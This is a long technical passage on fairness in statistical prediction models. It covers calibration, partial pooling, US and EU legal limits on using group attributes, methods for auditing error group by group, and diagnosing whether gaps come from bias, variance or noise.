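Liu and colleagues checked this on census records of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When they sorted people into ten bands by predicted probability, the share in each band who actually earned that much was similar across groups defined by sex and by race. Leaving out the group attribute made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every band. Overlap is a lenient standard for a small group, though, because its intervals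 are wide.

Calibrated predictions can also be much less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose everyone in one group gets a prediction of 50%, and everyone in another gets either 10% or 90%. If all of these match the actual rates, both groups are perfectly calibrated, but the expected squared error is 0.25 in the first group and 0.09 in the second. Calibration also doesn't ensure that people with the same outcome get the same average prediction in every group. In the census data, average predictions differed between groups even among people with the same actual income status, and more training data did not close that gap. Liu and colleagues proved that such a gap is to be expected whenever the groups have different rates of the outcome and perfect prediction is impossible.

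### The price of a separate fit

The theorem about worst-group risk concerns error on the training data, but people in a small group care about error on new cases. A model that fits each group separately can predict new cases poorly when a group has little data. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore errors from small samples.

For linear regression, the added error has a simple formula. Suppose a group's outcomes follow a linear model with $p$ features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the features are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. An analyst fits the model by least squares to $n$ members of the group, whose features form the matrix $X$.

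- The estimated coefficients miss the true ones by a random amount with covariance $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$.
- For a new member of the group, the expected squared miss that results is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,(X^\top X)^{-1}\big)$, where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
- Over repeated samples, $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ averages $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$, and the trace of $\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}$ is $p$.

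The expected excess error is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,p}{n-p-1},$$

as long as $n$ is larger than $p+1$. On the training data, meanwhile, the expected error is $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$, which is lower than the noise, because the fit has partly adapted to the noise. With ten features and a noise variance of 1, the formulas give the following.

| Group members in the data | Error on the training data | Error on new members | Excess error |
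|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.11 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The group of 20 has a lower training error than the group of 1,000, but its true error is twice as high. An analyst who minimised worst-group training risk would therefore conclude that the larger group needed help.

This problem can be extreme in large neural networks. Singh and colleagues mention that a network flexible enough to fit the training data almost perfectly has a loss near zero in every group but can still predict badly for new people.

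If both groups have the same coefficients, a pooled fit to all 1,020 people has an excess error of about 0.01 for everyone, and fitting the groups separately only makes predictions worse for the smaller one. If the coefficients differ, the pooled fit's predictions for the smaller group are off by almost the full difference between the two groups. Even then, separate fits are better for the smaller group only when the mean squared difference between the two groups' true predictions exceeds about 1.15, which is more than the noise variance. Smaller differences are still real, but twenty people are too few to estimate them well with ten features.

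One reason to prefer a single model, given in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021), is that larger amounts of data from related groups can partly make up for a small sample. The pooled fit borrows from that data crudely, since it ignores all differences between the groups.

### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model is a compromise between a pooled fit and separate fits. It treats each group's coefficients as latent variables that scatter around a common value. In the simplest case there are no predictors, and each group $k$ has a true mean $\theta_k$. The model assumes that these means follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that individual outcomes scatter around $\theta_k$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Write $\bar y_k$ for the average outcome of the $n_k$ members of the group in the data. The most probable value of $\theta_k$ then minimises

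$$\frac{n_k}{\sigma^2}(\bar y_k-\theta_k)^2+\frac{1}{\tau^2}(\theta_k-\mu)^2 .$$

The first term penalises distance from the group's own data and the second penalises distance from the common value. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\theta_k=w_k\,\bar y_k+(1-w_k)\,\mu,\qquad w_k=\frac{n_k}{n_k+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the group's own mean and the common value. The weight on the common value, $1-w_k$, falls as $n_k$ rises, so the model shrinks the smallest group's estimate most. The next table shows this for $\sigma^2=10$ and $\tau^2=1$, treating $\mu$ as known.

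| Group size | Weight on own mean | Expected squared error, own mean only | Expected squared error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Partial pooling halves the smallest group's expected error and leaves the largest group's almost unchanged. The same reasoning applies to slopes, except that the spread of a group's predictor values matters as well as its size. A small group with widely spread values may therefore need less shrinkage than a larger group whose values are all similar.

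$\mu$ usually has to come from the data as well. The standard estimate weights each group's mean in proportion to $1/(\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_k)$. This gives the group of 1,000 about twice the weight of the group of 10, compared with a hundred times in a pooled fit. Adding more people to an already large group hardly changes $\mu$.

The expected errors in the table are averages over all the groups that are plausible under the model. For a group of ten whose true mean lies a distance $d$ from $\mu$, the expected squared error of partial pooling is $0.25+0.25d^2$, compared with 1 for the group's own mean. The partial pooling error is 0.25 if $d$ is 0 and 1.25 if $d$ is 2, and the two methods break even at $d\approx1.7$. Partial pooling therefore helps a small group that resembles the others but hurts one that is truly unusual, because the model treats part of that group's difference as chance.

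The method also needs enough groups to estimate $\tau^2$, the variance between them. With only a majority and one minority, the data contain a single difference between groups, so the amount of shrinkage depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

### Whether a model may use the group attribute

A model with group terms, shrunk or not, needs a person's group as an input for every prediction. The law may forbid this for many sensitive attributes.

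American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, disproportionately harming a protected group through a rule that looks neutral. If a credit model has a coefficient for race, two applicants who differ only in race get different scores. A lender would find that hard to defend against a charge of disparate treatment, even if it added the coefficient to make predictions for a minority more accurate. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and several other characteristics.

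The rules on disparate impact in lending changed on 21 July 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the regulation had for decades contained an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. The new rule removes the test. It also bars for-profit lenders from basing special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups on certain protected characteristics, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains.

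The rule removes one legal reason for lenders to check whether a neutral-looking model serves some groups worse, although the Fair Housing Act and state laws still apply (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). It does not make it easier to put race into a credit model, because the ban on disparate treatment remains. Two lawsuits are challenging the rule, one filed in Washington in May and the other in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced the Massachusetts suit on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Washington plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments in that case run until January 2027.

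Leaving the attribute out does not entirely remove the legal difficulty. If other features reveal a person's group, a flexible model can fit each group almost as well as it could with the attribute included. This helps accuracy and is what recoverability requires, but those features then act as proxies for the attribute. Financial Services Perspectives reports that the new rule still treats the use of proxies as intentional discrimination. A lender that chose features because they reveal race would be taking an obvious risk. The law seems less clear for a lender whose model picked up such a pattern by itself, since the rule now depends on intent.

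Another option is to use the attribute only during training. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) lists this as an advantage of minimax fitting over separate models, because the finished model does not need the attribute as an input. Two applicants with the same features then get the same score, whatever their groups. But someone still has to collect the attribute for the training data.

European Union data protection law restricts even that, giving special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other matters, though not age or sex. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, adding an Article 4a that allows organisations to process specially protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The earlier provision covered only the providers of high-risk AI systems. The new one also covers organisations that use those systems, and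 providers and users of other AI systems and models. It does not require these additional organisations to look for bias. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 but have been delayed until December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose, and the organisation must record why. It must also restrict access to the data, not pass them on to others, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. These conditions suit an organisation that wants to compare errors across groups and then refit its model, but they suit a model with group terms poorly, because it would need the attribute for every new person for as long as it was in use.

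## Measuring error group by group

Checking whether a model is less accurate for some groups requires each person's prediction, actual outcome and group. These people should not be in the training data, because error measured on that data can understate the model's error for a small group. The auditor also has to decide what to measure and which groups to compare, and either decision can change which group appears worst off.

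### Four measures of a group's error

The mean squared error of a group's members estimates its group risk. It has two parts:

$$\text{MSE}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k} r_i^2=\bar r_k^{\,2}+\text{variance of the residuals in group }k .$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the mean residual, which is positive when the model predicts too low for the group on average. A third measure, $R^2$, is the share of the group's variation in outcomes that the model explains, or 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. The fourth is the group's excess error over the best model of the same kind. The measures can disagree:

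| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the outcome | 100 | 25 |
| Lowest achievable mean squared error | 36 | 10 |
| Mean squared error | 40 | 20 |
| Mean residual | 0 | 3 |
| $R^2$ | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Excess error | 4 | 10 |

Group A has the larger mean squared error, but group B is worse on the other three measures. B's mean residual of 3 accounts for 9 of its 10 units of excess error, so adding 3 to every prediction for B would remove those 9 units.

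Mean squared error is the natural choice when each individual miss does harm. The mean residual matters more when someone adds up predictions over a whole group. In several American insurance markets, regulators adjust payments to health insurers with formulas that predict each member's costs, usually by least squares. If a formula predicts too little for people with some condition, insurers lose money on them and have a reason to design plans that put them off. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, fitted such a formula to 100,000 people, 13.8% of whom had a mental health or substance use disorder. Least squares predicted $1,872 a year too little for this group and $293 too much for everyone else. A version that they constrained to match the group's average spending was only $46 too low. Yet the overall $R^2$ was 12.9% for the first formula and 12.4% for the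 second, so an auditor who looked only at overall fit would have slightly preferred the one that underpays by $1,872. (Getting the average right does little for individual predictions. Both formulas leave about seven-eighths of the variation in spending unexplained.)

$R^2$ is a poor basis for comparing groups because it depends on how much the outcome varies within each one. Group B's errors are smaller than A's, but its outcomes vary so little that the model explains only a fifth of the variation. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case involving polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The researchers applied the scores to 69,500 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and sorted these people by their genetic distance from those whose data had produced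 the scores. For white blood cell count, the share of variation explained dropped to near zero even at a short distance, while squared error fell.

Excess error helps distinguish groups that any model would predict badly from groups that this model predicts less accurately than it could. Calculating it requires the lowest achievable error, which is unknown. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* estimates that minimum by repeatedly choosing and fitting a model on most of a group's members and testing it on the rest. It then subtracts a margin for chance, because an estimate that is too high would hide part of the group's excess error.

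This works badly for very small groups because models fitted to them alone are poor. For the group of twenty in the earlier example, a separate fit had an error of 2.11 on new members, although the lowest achievable error was 1. A pooled fit with an error of 2 would therefore seem to have no excess error. The margin is wider for smaller groups, which partly offsets this, but the paper treats it as a heuristic.

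### Which groups to compare

Comparing error by one attribute at a time can miss a badly served group. Suppose four groups are equally large, and the mean squared error is 1 for Black men and white women but 9 for Black women and white men. The mean squared error is then 5 for each race and 5 for each sex, so comparing by race alone or by sex alone shows no difference. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, credit an example of this kind to Kearns and colleagues, who call the problem fairness gerrymandering.

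Errors can be compared across intersections of attributes, but the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five racial categories and eight age bands make 80 groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 complete combinations, or 59,049 groups if a group can leave some attributes unspecified. Many of these groups are almost empty. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested a model on about 14,650 people from American census data. The smallest racial category made up 0.9% of them and the smallest age band 0.1%. If race and age were unrelated, the expected number of people in both would be 0.13.

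Auditors therefore often set a minimum group size, and *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analysing model performance, has a setting for it. A minimum avoids meaningless figures, but it can exclude the people an intersectional audit is for. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and omits groups with fewer than eight people. In its breakdown of women by race and age, this cutoff excluded Hispanic women in all three age bands. According to *KAISEN* (2026), a clean audit can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor tested the wrong features, or that the group was too small to show anything, and the printed result looks the same each time. An auditor should at least list the omitted groups and their sizes.

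With continuous attributes such as age, the auditor also has to choose the cut points, and that choice can hide large errors. Suppose a model serves people aged 18 to 77, with equal numbers at every age, and its mean squared error is 9 for those aged 23 to 27 and 1 for everyone else. If the auditor splits the population at 40, the worse band has an error of 2.8, while splitting at 25 gives 3.3 and splitting at 28 gives 5. The error of 9 shows up only if ages 23 to 27 have their own band. *Fair Forests* (2017) describes the same weakness in a model trained to be fair across a single cut at age 25, which left room for disparities in nearby ranges such as 21 to 24 and 26 to 30.

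One alternative is to derive the group boundaries from the data. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) does this for skin tone, which researchers usually divide into fixed categories. Its method looks for the partition that maximises the variance between groups in the rate of positive outcomes. With two groups, that variance is $\pi(1-\pi)D^2$, where $\pi$ is one group's share of the population and $D$ is the gap in rates. A gap of 0.5 between 1% of people and everyone else gives a variance of 0.0025, while a gap of 0.15 between two halves of the population gives 0.0056. So the method finds divisions that fixed categories would miss, but it can still miss a very small group with a very large gap.

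The usual categories may also be the wrong ones. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* reports that, among people with European ancestries, accuracy was 14% lower in the tenth genetically furthest from the training data than in the closest tenth. Wang and colleagues found that genetic distance explained only about 0.5% of the variation in individual squared errors for height. For most of the 15 traits they studied, an index of deprivation explained more than genetic distance did, though still very little, and an audit by ancestry alone would have missed this.

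With so many possible partitions, some will show a large gap by chance, and others will hide a real one. It is best to fix the partition before fitting the model, so that nobody can choose the groups based on the results. An auditor who searches for the worst partition should measure its gap on new data.

### Every possible group

Could an audit avoid the choice by looking for the largest gap over all possible groups? Khani and colleagues studied this for losses between 0 and 1. They defined the maximum weighted loss discrepancy as

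$$\max_g\; w(g)\,\big|R_g-R\big| ,$$

where $R_g$ is the risk of group $g$, $R$ is the average risk, and $w(g)$ is the weight that the auditor gives the group.

If all groups have equal weight, no method can estimate the largest gap reliably. Suppose the largest gap in a population is below one half, and we replace one person in 10,000 with newcomers, half of whom have a loss of 0 and half a loss of 1. The largest gap is now at least one half, because no average can be less than one half away from both 0 and 1. Yet a sample of 1,000 people contains no newcomers about 90% of the time, and it then looks just like a sample from the original population. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the newcomers could be rarer still.

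Estimation becomes possible if small groups get less weight. Let $a$ be a group's share of the population and set its weight to $a^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. The group with the largest weighted gap in the sample is then always the people with the highest losses or those with the lowest, so a computer can find it by sorting everyone by loss and trying each cut-off. A smaller $k$ protects small groups more but needs more data. To halve the estimation error, the paper's guarantee requires about 16 times as many people when $k=1$ and 64 times as many when $k=\tfrac12$.

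The case $k=\tfrac12$ has a simple link to the variance of individual losses. The members of group $g$ alone contribute at least $a(R_g-R)^2$ to that variance, so

$$|R_g-R|\;\le\;\frac{\text{standard deviation of the losses}}{\sqrt a} .$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.14 for a group with a 50% share. For a group with a 1% share, the bound is 1, which is uninformative for losses between 0 and 1 because the gap can't exceed 1 anyway.

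Khani and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on four datasets with a penalty on the variance of losses among people with the same actual outcome. The penalty halved this variance and raised the average loss by only 2–3%. However, halving the variance lowers a bound of this kind by only about 29%. The variance can also fall because predictions get worse for people the model had predicted well. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that a report without figures for each group can record a gain in fairness when the model has become worse for everyone. The auditor should therefore report each group's error as well as the gaps between groups.

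### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose a group's residuals follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A squared residual then has mean $\sigma^2$ and variance $2\sigma^4$. The average of $n$ independent squared residuals has variance $2\sigma^4/n$, so the standard error of the group's mean squared error is

$$\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} .$$

For 50 people, the standard error is 20% of the error itself, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±39%. Reducing the standard error to 5% takes 800 people. Outcomes with occasional extreme values, such as medical costs, require more people. The 2 in the formula is the kurtosis of a Gaussian distribution, 3, minus 1. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and if it is 9 instead of 3, the standard error for 50 people doubles to 40%.

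The problem is more serious when we pick out the worst of many groups. The table shows how far the highest measured error will exceed the true error on average, assuming that every group has the same true error and Gaussian residuals.

| Number of groups | 50 people in each | 1,000 people in each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 7% |
| 20 | 41% | 9% |
| 100 | 57% | 12% |

With 100 groups of 50, the lowest measured error is also about 43% too low on average. The worst group then appears to have nearly three times the error of the best, even though the model is equally accurate for all of them.

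Lum and colleagues found the same exaggeration in measures of classification accuracy. They split 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and tried six ways of summarising disparity, including the gap between the best and worst groups. All six overstated the true disparity on average, and by more when there were more groups. An auditor could conclude that a model is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands only because there are more languages.

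Their remedy uses the variance of the measured errors across groups, which on average equals the variance of the true errors plus the average sampling variance. The auditor estimates the sampling variance and subtracts it. For groups of 50 with a true error of about 1, the sampling variance is about 0.04. If the measured errors have a variance of 0.05, only about 0.01 reflects real differences between groups. The true errors then have a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with 0.22 for the measured errors.

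Auditors often calculate uncertainty intervals with the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the existing data to see how much a result varies. But resampling adds noise of its own. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical accuracy, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 runs, even after the simple correction. With a second correction, for the noise from resampling, the intervals contained zero in more than 99% of runs. On the census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between racial and age groups in how often the model recognised high earners. After both corrections, the intervals included zero.

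To name particular groups, an auditor can widen each group's margin of error to allow for the number of comparisons. With 20 groups of 50 people, the margin grows from ±39% to about ±60%. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) develops more refined bounds for many groups at once. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap beyond its margin of error. With a margin of 8 percentage points, a 12-point difference in approval rates scores 4 and a 6-point difference scores 0. This prevents developers from making a model worse to fix a gap that is only noise. But a score of 0 doesn't establish that there is no gap, and a group of ten people will score 0 unless its gap is very large.

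### When outcomes exist only for selected people

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. Errors measured among selected people can therefore be misleading about the whole group. Suppose a lender rejects 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 2. Its model has a mean squared error of 0.10 among accepted applicants in both groups, but among rejected applicants the error would be 0.15 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 2. An audit of accepted applicants would show no gap, although the errors over all applicants are 0.11 in group 1 and 0.19 in group 2.

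Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, proved that, for three common measures of disparity, there can be zero disparity among accepted people but still some disparity overall. Filling in the missing outcomes with a second model does not solve the problem. If $q_k$ is group $k$'s rejection rate and $e_k$ is the second model's average error on its rejected members, the measured difference in average outcomes between the groups is off by $q_1e_1-q_2e_2$. For example, if the second model understates repayment by 5 percentage points among rejected people in both groups, and the lender's rejection rate is 40 percentage points higher for group 2, the comparison is off by 2 points.

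Accepted people who resemble the rejected ones can stand in for them if the auditor gives them more weight. This requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance, so a lender that wants a reliable audit may have to approve a few applicants it would normally reject. (Recorded outcomes can also be wrong, which is a separate problem.)

### What equal error does not show

Equal accuracy is one of several proposed criteria for fairness. *Demographic parity* requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, whatever the actual outcomes. *Equalised odds* requires this only among people with the same actual outcome. For yes-or-no predictions, this means the groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Calibration within each group is another criterion.

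Equal mean squared error across groups does not guarantee demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, or that a model errs in the same direction for each group. Suppose the outcome is 10 for everyone in one group and 20 for everyone in another. A perfect model has zero error in both groups but violates demographic parity. A model that predicts 15 for everyone satisfies demographic parity and has a mean squared error of 25 in both groups, but its predictions are 5 too high for the first group and 5 too low for the second.

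Some of the criteria also conflict with each other. Let $p$ be the share of a group who will default on a loan, TPR the share of defaulters whom a model flags, FPR the share of repayers whom it flags, and PPV the share of flagged people who do default. Counting the flagged people gives

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR}+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

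If two groups have different default rates but equal PPV and TPR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model flags no repayers or no defaulters at all. Take 1,000 people in each group, default rates of 50% and 20%, and a PPV and TPR of 80% in both:

- In the group with the higher default rate, the model flags 400 of the 500 defaulters and 100 of the 500 repayers. The false positive rate is 20%.
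- In the other group, it flags 160 of the 200 defaulters and 40 of the 800 repayers. The false positive rate is 5%.

The overall error rates also differ, at 20% and 8%. Equal PPV is the equivalent of calibration for yes-or-no predictions, so this example shows the conflict between calibration and equalised odds. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2017), whom Zink and Rose cite on the trade-offs between criteria, proved results of this kind. Unless prediction is perfect, more data or a better algorithm cannot remove the conflict, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most in each case.

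Much recent work on fair regression pursues demographic parity, which can increase a small group's errors. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most accurate predictor that satisfies it. For squared error, the method finds a person's rank within their own group and averages the best predictions at that rank across all the groups, weighted by group share. Suppose the best predictions have the same spread in two groups but are 10 higher in the second, and the groups' shares are 90% and 10%. The method then raises every prediction in the first group by 1 and lowers every prediction in the second by 9. This adds 1 to the majority's mean squared error and 81 to the minority's, the same errors that a single mean produced for ninety people at 0 and ten at 10.

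Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, let the two distributions differ by a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 4 in the same example, the added errors fall to 0.36 and 29.16. They also note that earlier work treats limits on the differences between groups' predictions and limits on each group's loss as separate criteria. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) reports that some measures of the parity gap grow when the auditor sorts predictions into finer bins, although this did not change the ranking of the methods it compared.

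Demographic parity makes sense for someone who thinks the difference in outcomes between the groups is itself unjust and should not carry over into decisions. Accuracy for the smaller group is a different aim, and the 81 units of added error show how much the two can conflict.

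## Finding the cause of a gap

An audit can show that a model is less accurate for one group than for another, but several problems can cause the same gap. The model may be too simple to fit both groups, the data may include too few people from one of them, or the features may be less predictive of that group's outcomes. A remedy for one problem can be useless for another. For example, if the model lacks an important predictor, recruiting many more people won't help much.

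### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. For a person in group $k$ with features $x$, define three predictions:

- $f^*(x)$ is the average outcome among all members of the group with those features. Under squared error, no prediction can do better.
- $f_D(x)$ is the prediction of the model fitted to a particular training set $D$.
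- $\bar f(x)$ is the average of $f_D(x)$ over all the training sets of the same size that chance could have produced.

The expected squared error for such a person is then

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f_D)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(y-f^*)^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(f^*-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(f_D-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

The cross terms vanish because $y-f^*$ and $f_D-\bar f$ both average to zero, and a new person's outcome is independent of the training set. Averaging over the group's members gives $R_k=N_k+B_k+V_k$, so the gap between two groups is the sum of a noise gap, a bias gap and a variance gap. These can offset each other, so a group with less noise and more variance than another may show no gap, even though more data would help it.

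Earlier examples contained both bias and variance. When the group slopes are 1 and 3 and the pooled slope is 1.2, the smaller group's excess error of $3.24v$ is bias, and it stays the same however many people join the data. When an analyst fits ten features to a group of twenty people, the excess error of 1.11 is variance. (For error rates, the decomposition has an odd feature. Where the model's usual prediction is wrong, variance lowers the error, because a chance fluctuation can only correct it.)

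Noise depends on the features and not on the model. Suppose it is 36 in one group and 10 in another. No model with these features can bring the first group's error below 36, so equal errors require at least 26 units of avoidable error in the second group. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, if noise differs between groups, equal expected errors require either more information or added bias or variance. They argue that most fairness methods add bias or variance to equalise errors, and that this makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure more features.

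### Reading learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's error on new people against the amount of training data. An analyst can draw one for each group by repeatedly taking random subsets of the existing records, refitting the model, and testing it on people held out from the fit. Chen and colleagues describe each curve by

$$\alpha_k\, n_k^{-\beta_k}+\delta_k ,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of group members in the training data. The part with $n_k$ shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The intercept $\delta_k$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which is the noise plus any bias that more data cannot remove.

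| Main cause of the gap | Effect of more data of the same kind | Effect of a richer model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Gap shrinks | Gap often grows | More people from the worse-served group |
| Bias | Gap remains | Gap shrinks, given enough data | A richer model, such as one with group-specific slopes |
| Noise | Gap remains | Gap remains | More informative features |

If the curves flatten out at different heights, they don't show whether bias or noise causes the gap. Trying a richer model helps to separate bias from noise, because the noise is the same for both models and cancels when the analyst subtracts one error from the other. If the gap persists, bias may still be the cause, since the analyst may have picked the wrong richer model.

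The intercept is also hard to estimate. Suppose a group's error is 0.50 with 1,000 people, 0.45 with 2,000 and 0.42 with 4,000. The curve through these points has an intercept of 0.375. With a last measurement of 0.425, the intercept would be 0.40, and with 0.415 it would be 0.33. An error of 0.005 in one measurement can move the intercept by about 0.04, which could easily exceed the gap between the groups. Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty when they extrapolated curves for simulated data.

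Some methods try to bound the noise without fitting a model. One compares each person with their nearest neighbours in the data. If people with almost identical features have different outcomes, no model can predict all of them correctly. Chen and colleagues applied this method to census records used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model had a higher error rate for men, although they made up two-thirds of the data. Noise probably explained much of this gap, because the estimated minimum error rate was between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women.

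When noise is the likely cause, the analyst still has to identify the missing features. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for groups of people for whom the gap is unusually large. In the census data, the model misclassified 41% of the high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs as low earners, but only 16% of the high-earning men. In all other jobs, the figures were much closer, at 54% for women and 46% for men. Perhaps "manager" covers jobs with very different salaries, and the other features distinguish these jobs better for men. If so, more detailed job categories might narrow the gap.

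They found a similar pattern when they predicted hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that adding more patients would not help. They recommended adding features instead, such as laboratory results and a more detailed medical history. Group size was a poor guide to accuracy in these data. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of the total and White patients made up 71%.

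### Collecting more data

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues concluded that the smaller group did need more data. They used the words of 13,244 book reviews from Goodreads to predict each reviewer's rating, from 1 to 5. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. A random forest had a mean squared error of 0.358 for these reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men.

The fitted learning curves had intercepts of 0.0013 for women's books and 0.0011 for men's, so Chen and colleagues attributed the gap to bias and variance. Intercepts this low are hard to believe because they imply that a model trained on enough reviews could predict ratings almost perfectly from the words. Two people can easily write much the same review and give different ratings, so the extrapolation is weak evidence that the noise is equal for both groups.

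They also tested the remedy directly. They kept 1,939 reviews of men's books and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that number to 1,939. With linear regression, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. This is better evidence than the intercepts. However, the experiment discarded most of the reviews of men's books, so it shows the effect of balancing a small dataset. Adding reviews of women's books to the full dataset might have a different effect.

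How should an analyst divide a limited budget between groups? *Representation Matters* proposes a learning curve in which data from other groups can help too:

$$R_k\approx c_k\,n_k^{-p}+d_k\,n^{-q}+\delta_k ,$$

where $n$ is the total number of people in the training data. If the total is fixed, only the part with $n_k$ depends on how the analyst divides it. Suppose that $c_k=c$ in every group. Minimising the average risk then means minimising $\sum_k a_k c\,n_k^{-p}$, and setting the derivatives equal gives

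$$n_k\;\propto\; a_k^{1/(p+1)} .$$

With $p=1$, average risk is lowest when each group's sample is proportional to the square root of its population share. For shares of 90% and 10%, the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so a sample of 1,000 people should include 250 from the smaller group instead of 100. The part of the error that depends on $n_k$ then falls from $c/100$ to $c/250$ for the smaller group and rises from $c/900$ to $c/750$ for the larger one. Its average, weighted by population share, falls by a fifth. So even an analyst who cares only about average risk should over-sample the smaller group if these assumptions hold.

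In the paper's experiments, the composition of the training data affected group accuracy more consistently than reweighting did. Giving more weight to a group with too few people helped, but less than having enough people from that group in the data. A small initial sample could also guide later collection, but this requires estimating the curve. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found such fits so unstable that they used straight lines instead.

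Alloula and colleagues also asked which groups benefit from a larger share of the data. They continued training image and text classifiers on datasets of a fixed size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A chest X-ray classifier was equally accurate for older patients whether all or none of the additional images came from them. But accuracy on skin images from one source was almost 10% lower if the additional training included none from that source.

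The distance between the groups in the model's internal representation predicted which groups would benefit, but a small share of the original training data and poor initial accuracy did not. If people with the same outcome have similar representations in both groups, a rule learned from one group also works for the other.

So far, the additional people have come from the same population as the existing ones. But a hospital that has used all its own records can only get more from other hospitals. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this approach with intensive care data from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its patients and then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. On average, the best choice of additional hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2%, the median choice raised it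 by 0.6%, and the worst lowered it by 4.1%.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, explained such mixed results as a trade-off. A larger dataset reduces variance, but records from a different hospital can add bias by pulling the model towards relationships that do not hold in the original hospital. They found that adding such records could lower accuracy both overall and for the worst-served group.

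Common rules for choosing the additional data did not work in Tan and colleagues' tests. A group's accuracy did not reliably improve when its share of the training data rose, when the hospital contributed more members of the group, or when the added patients resembled the existing ones more closely. But each test used only 400 patients, so chance could have hidden a real relationship. At one hospital, 42 of 2,529 patients were Black, which means about seven in a test set of that size.

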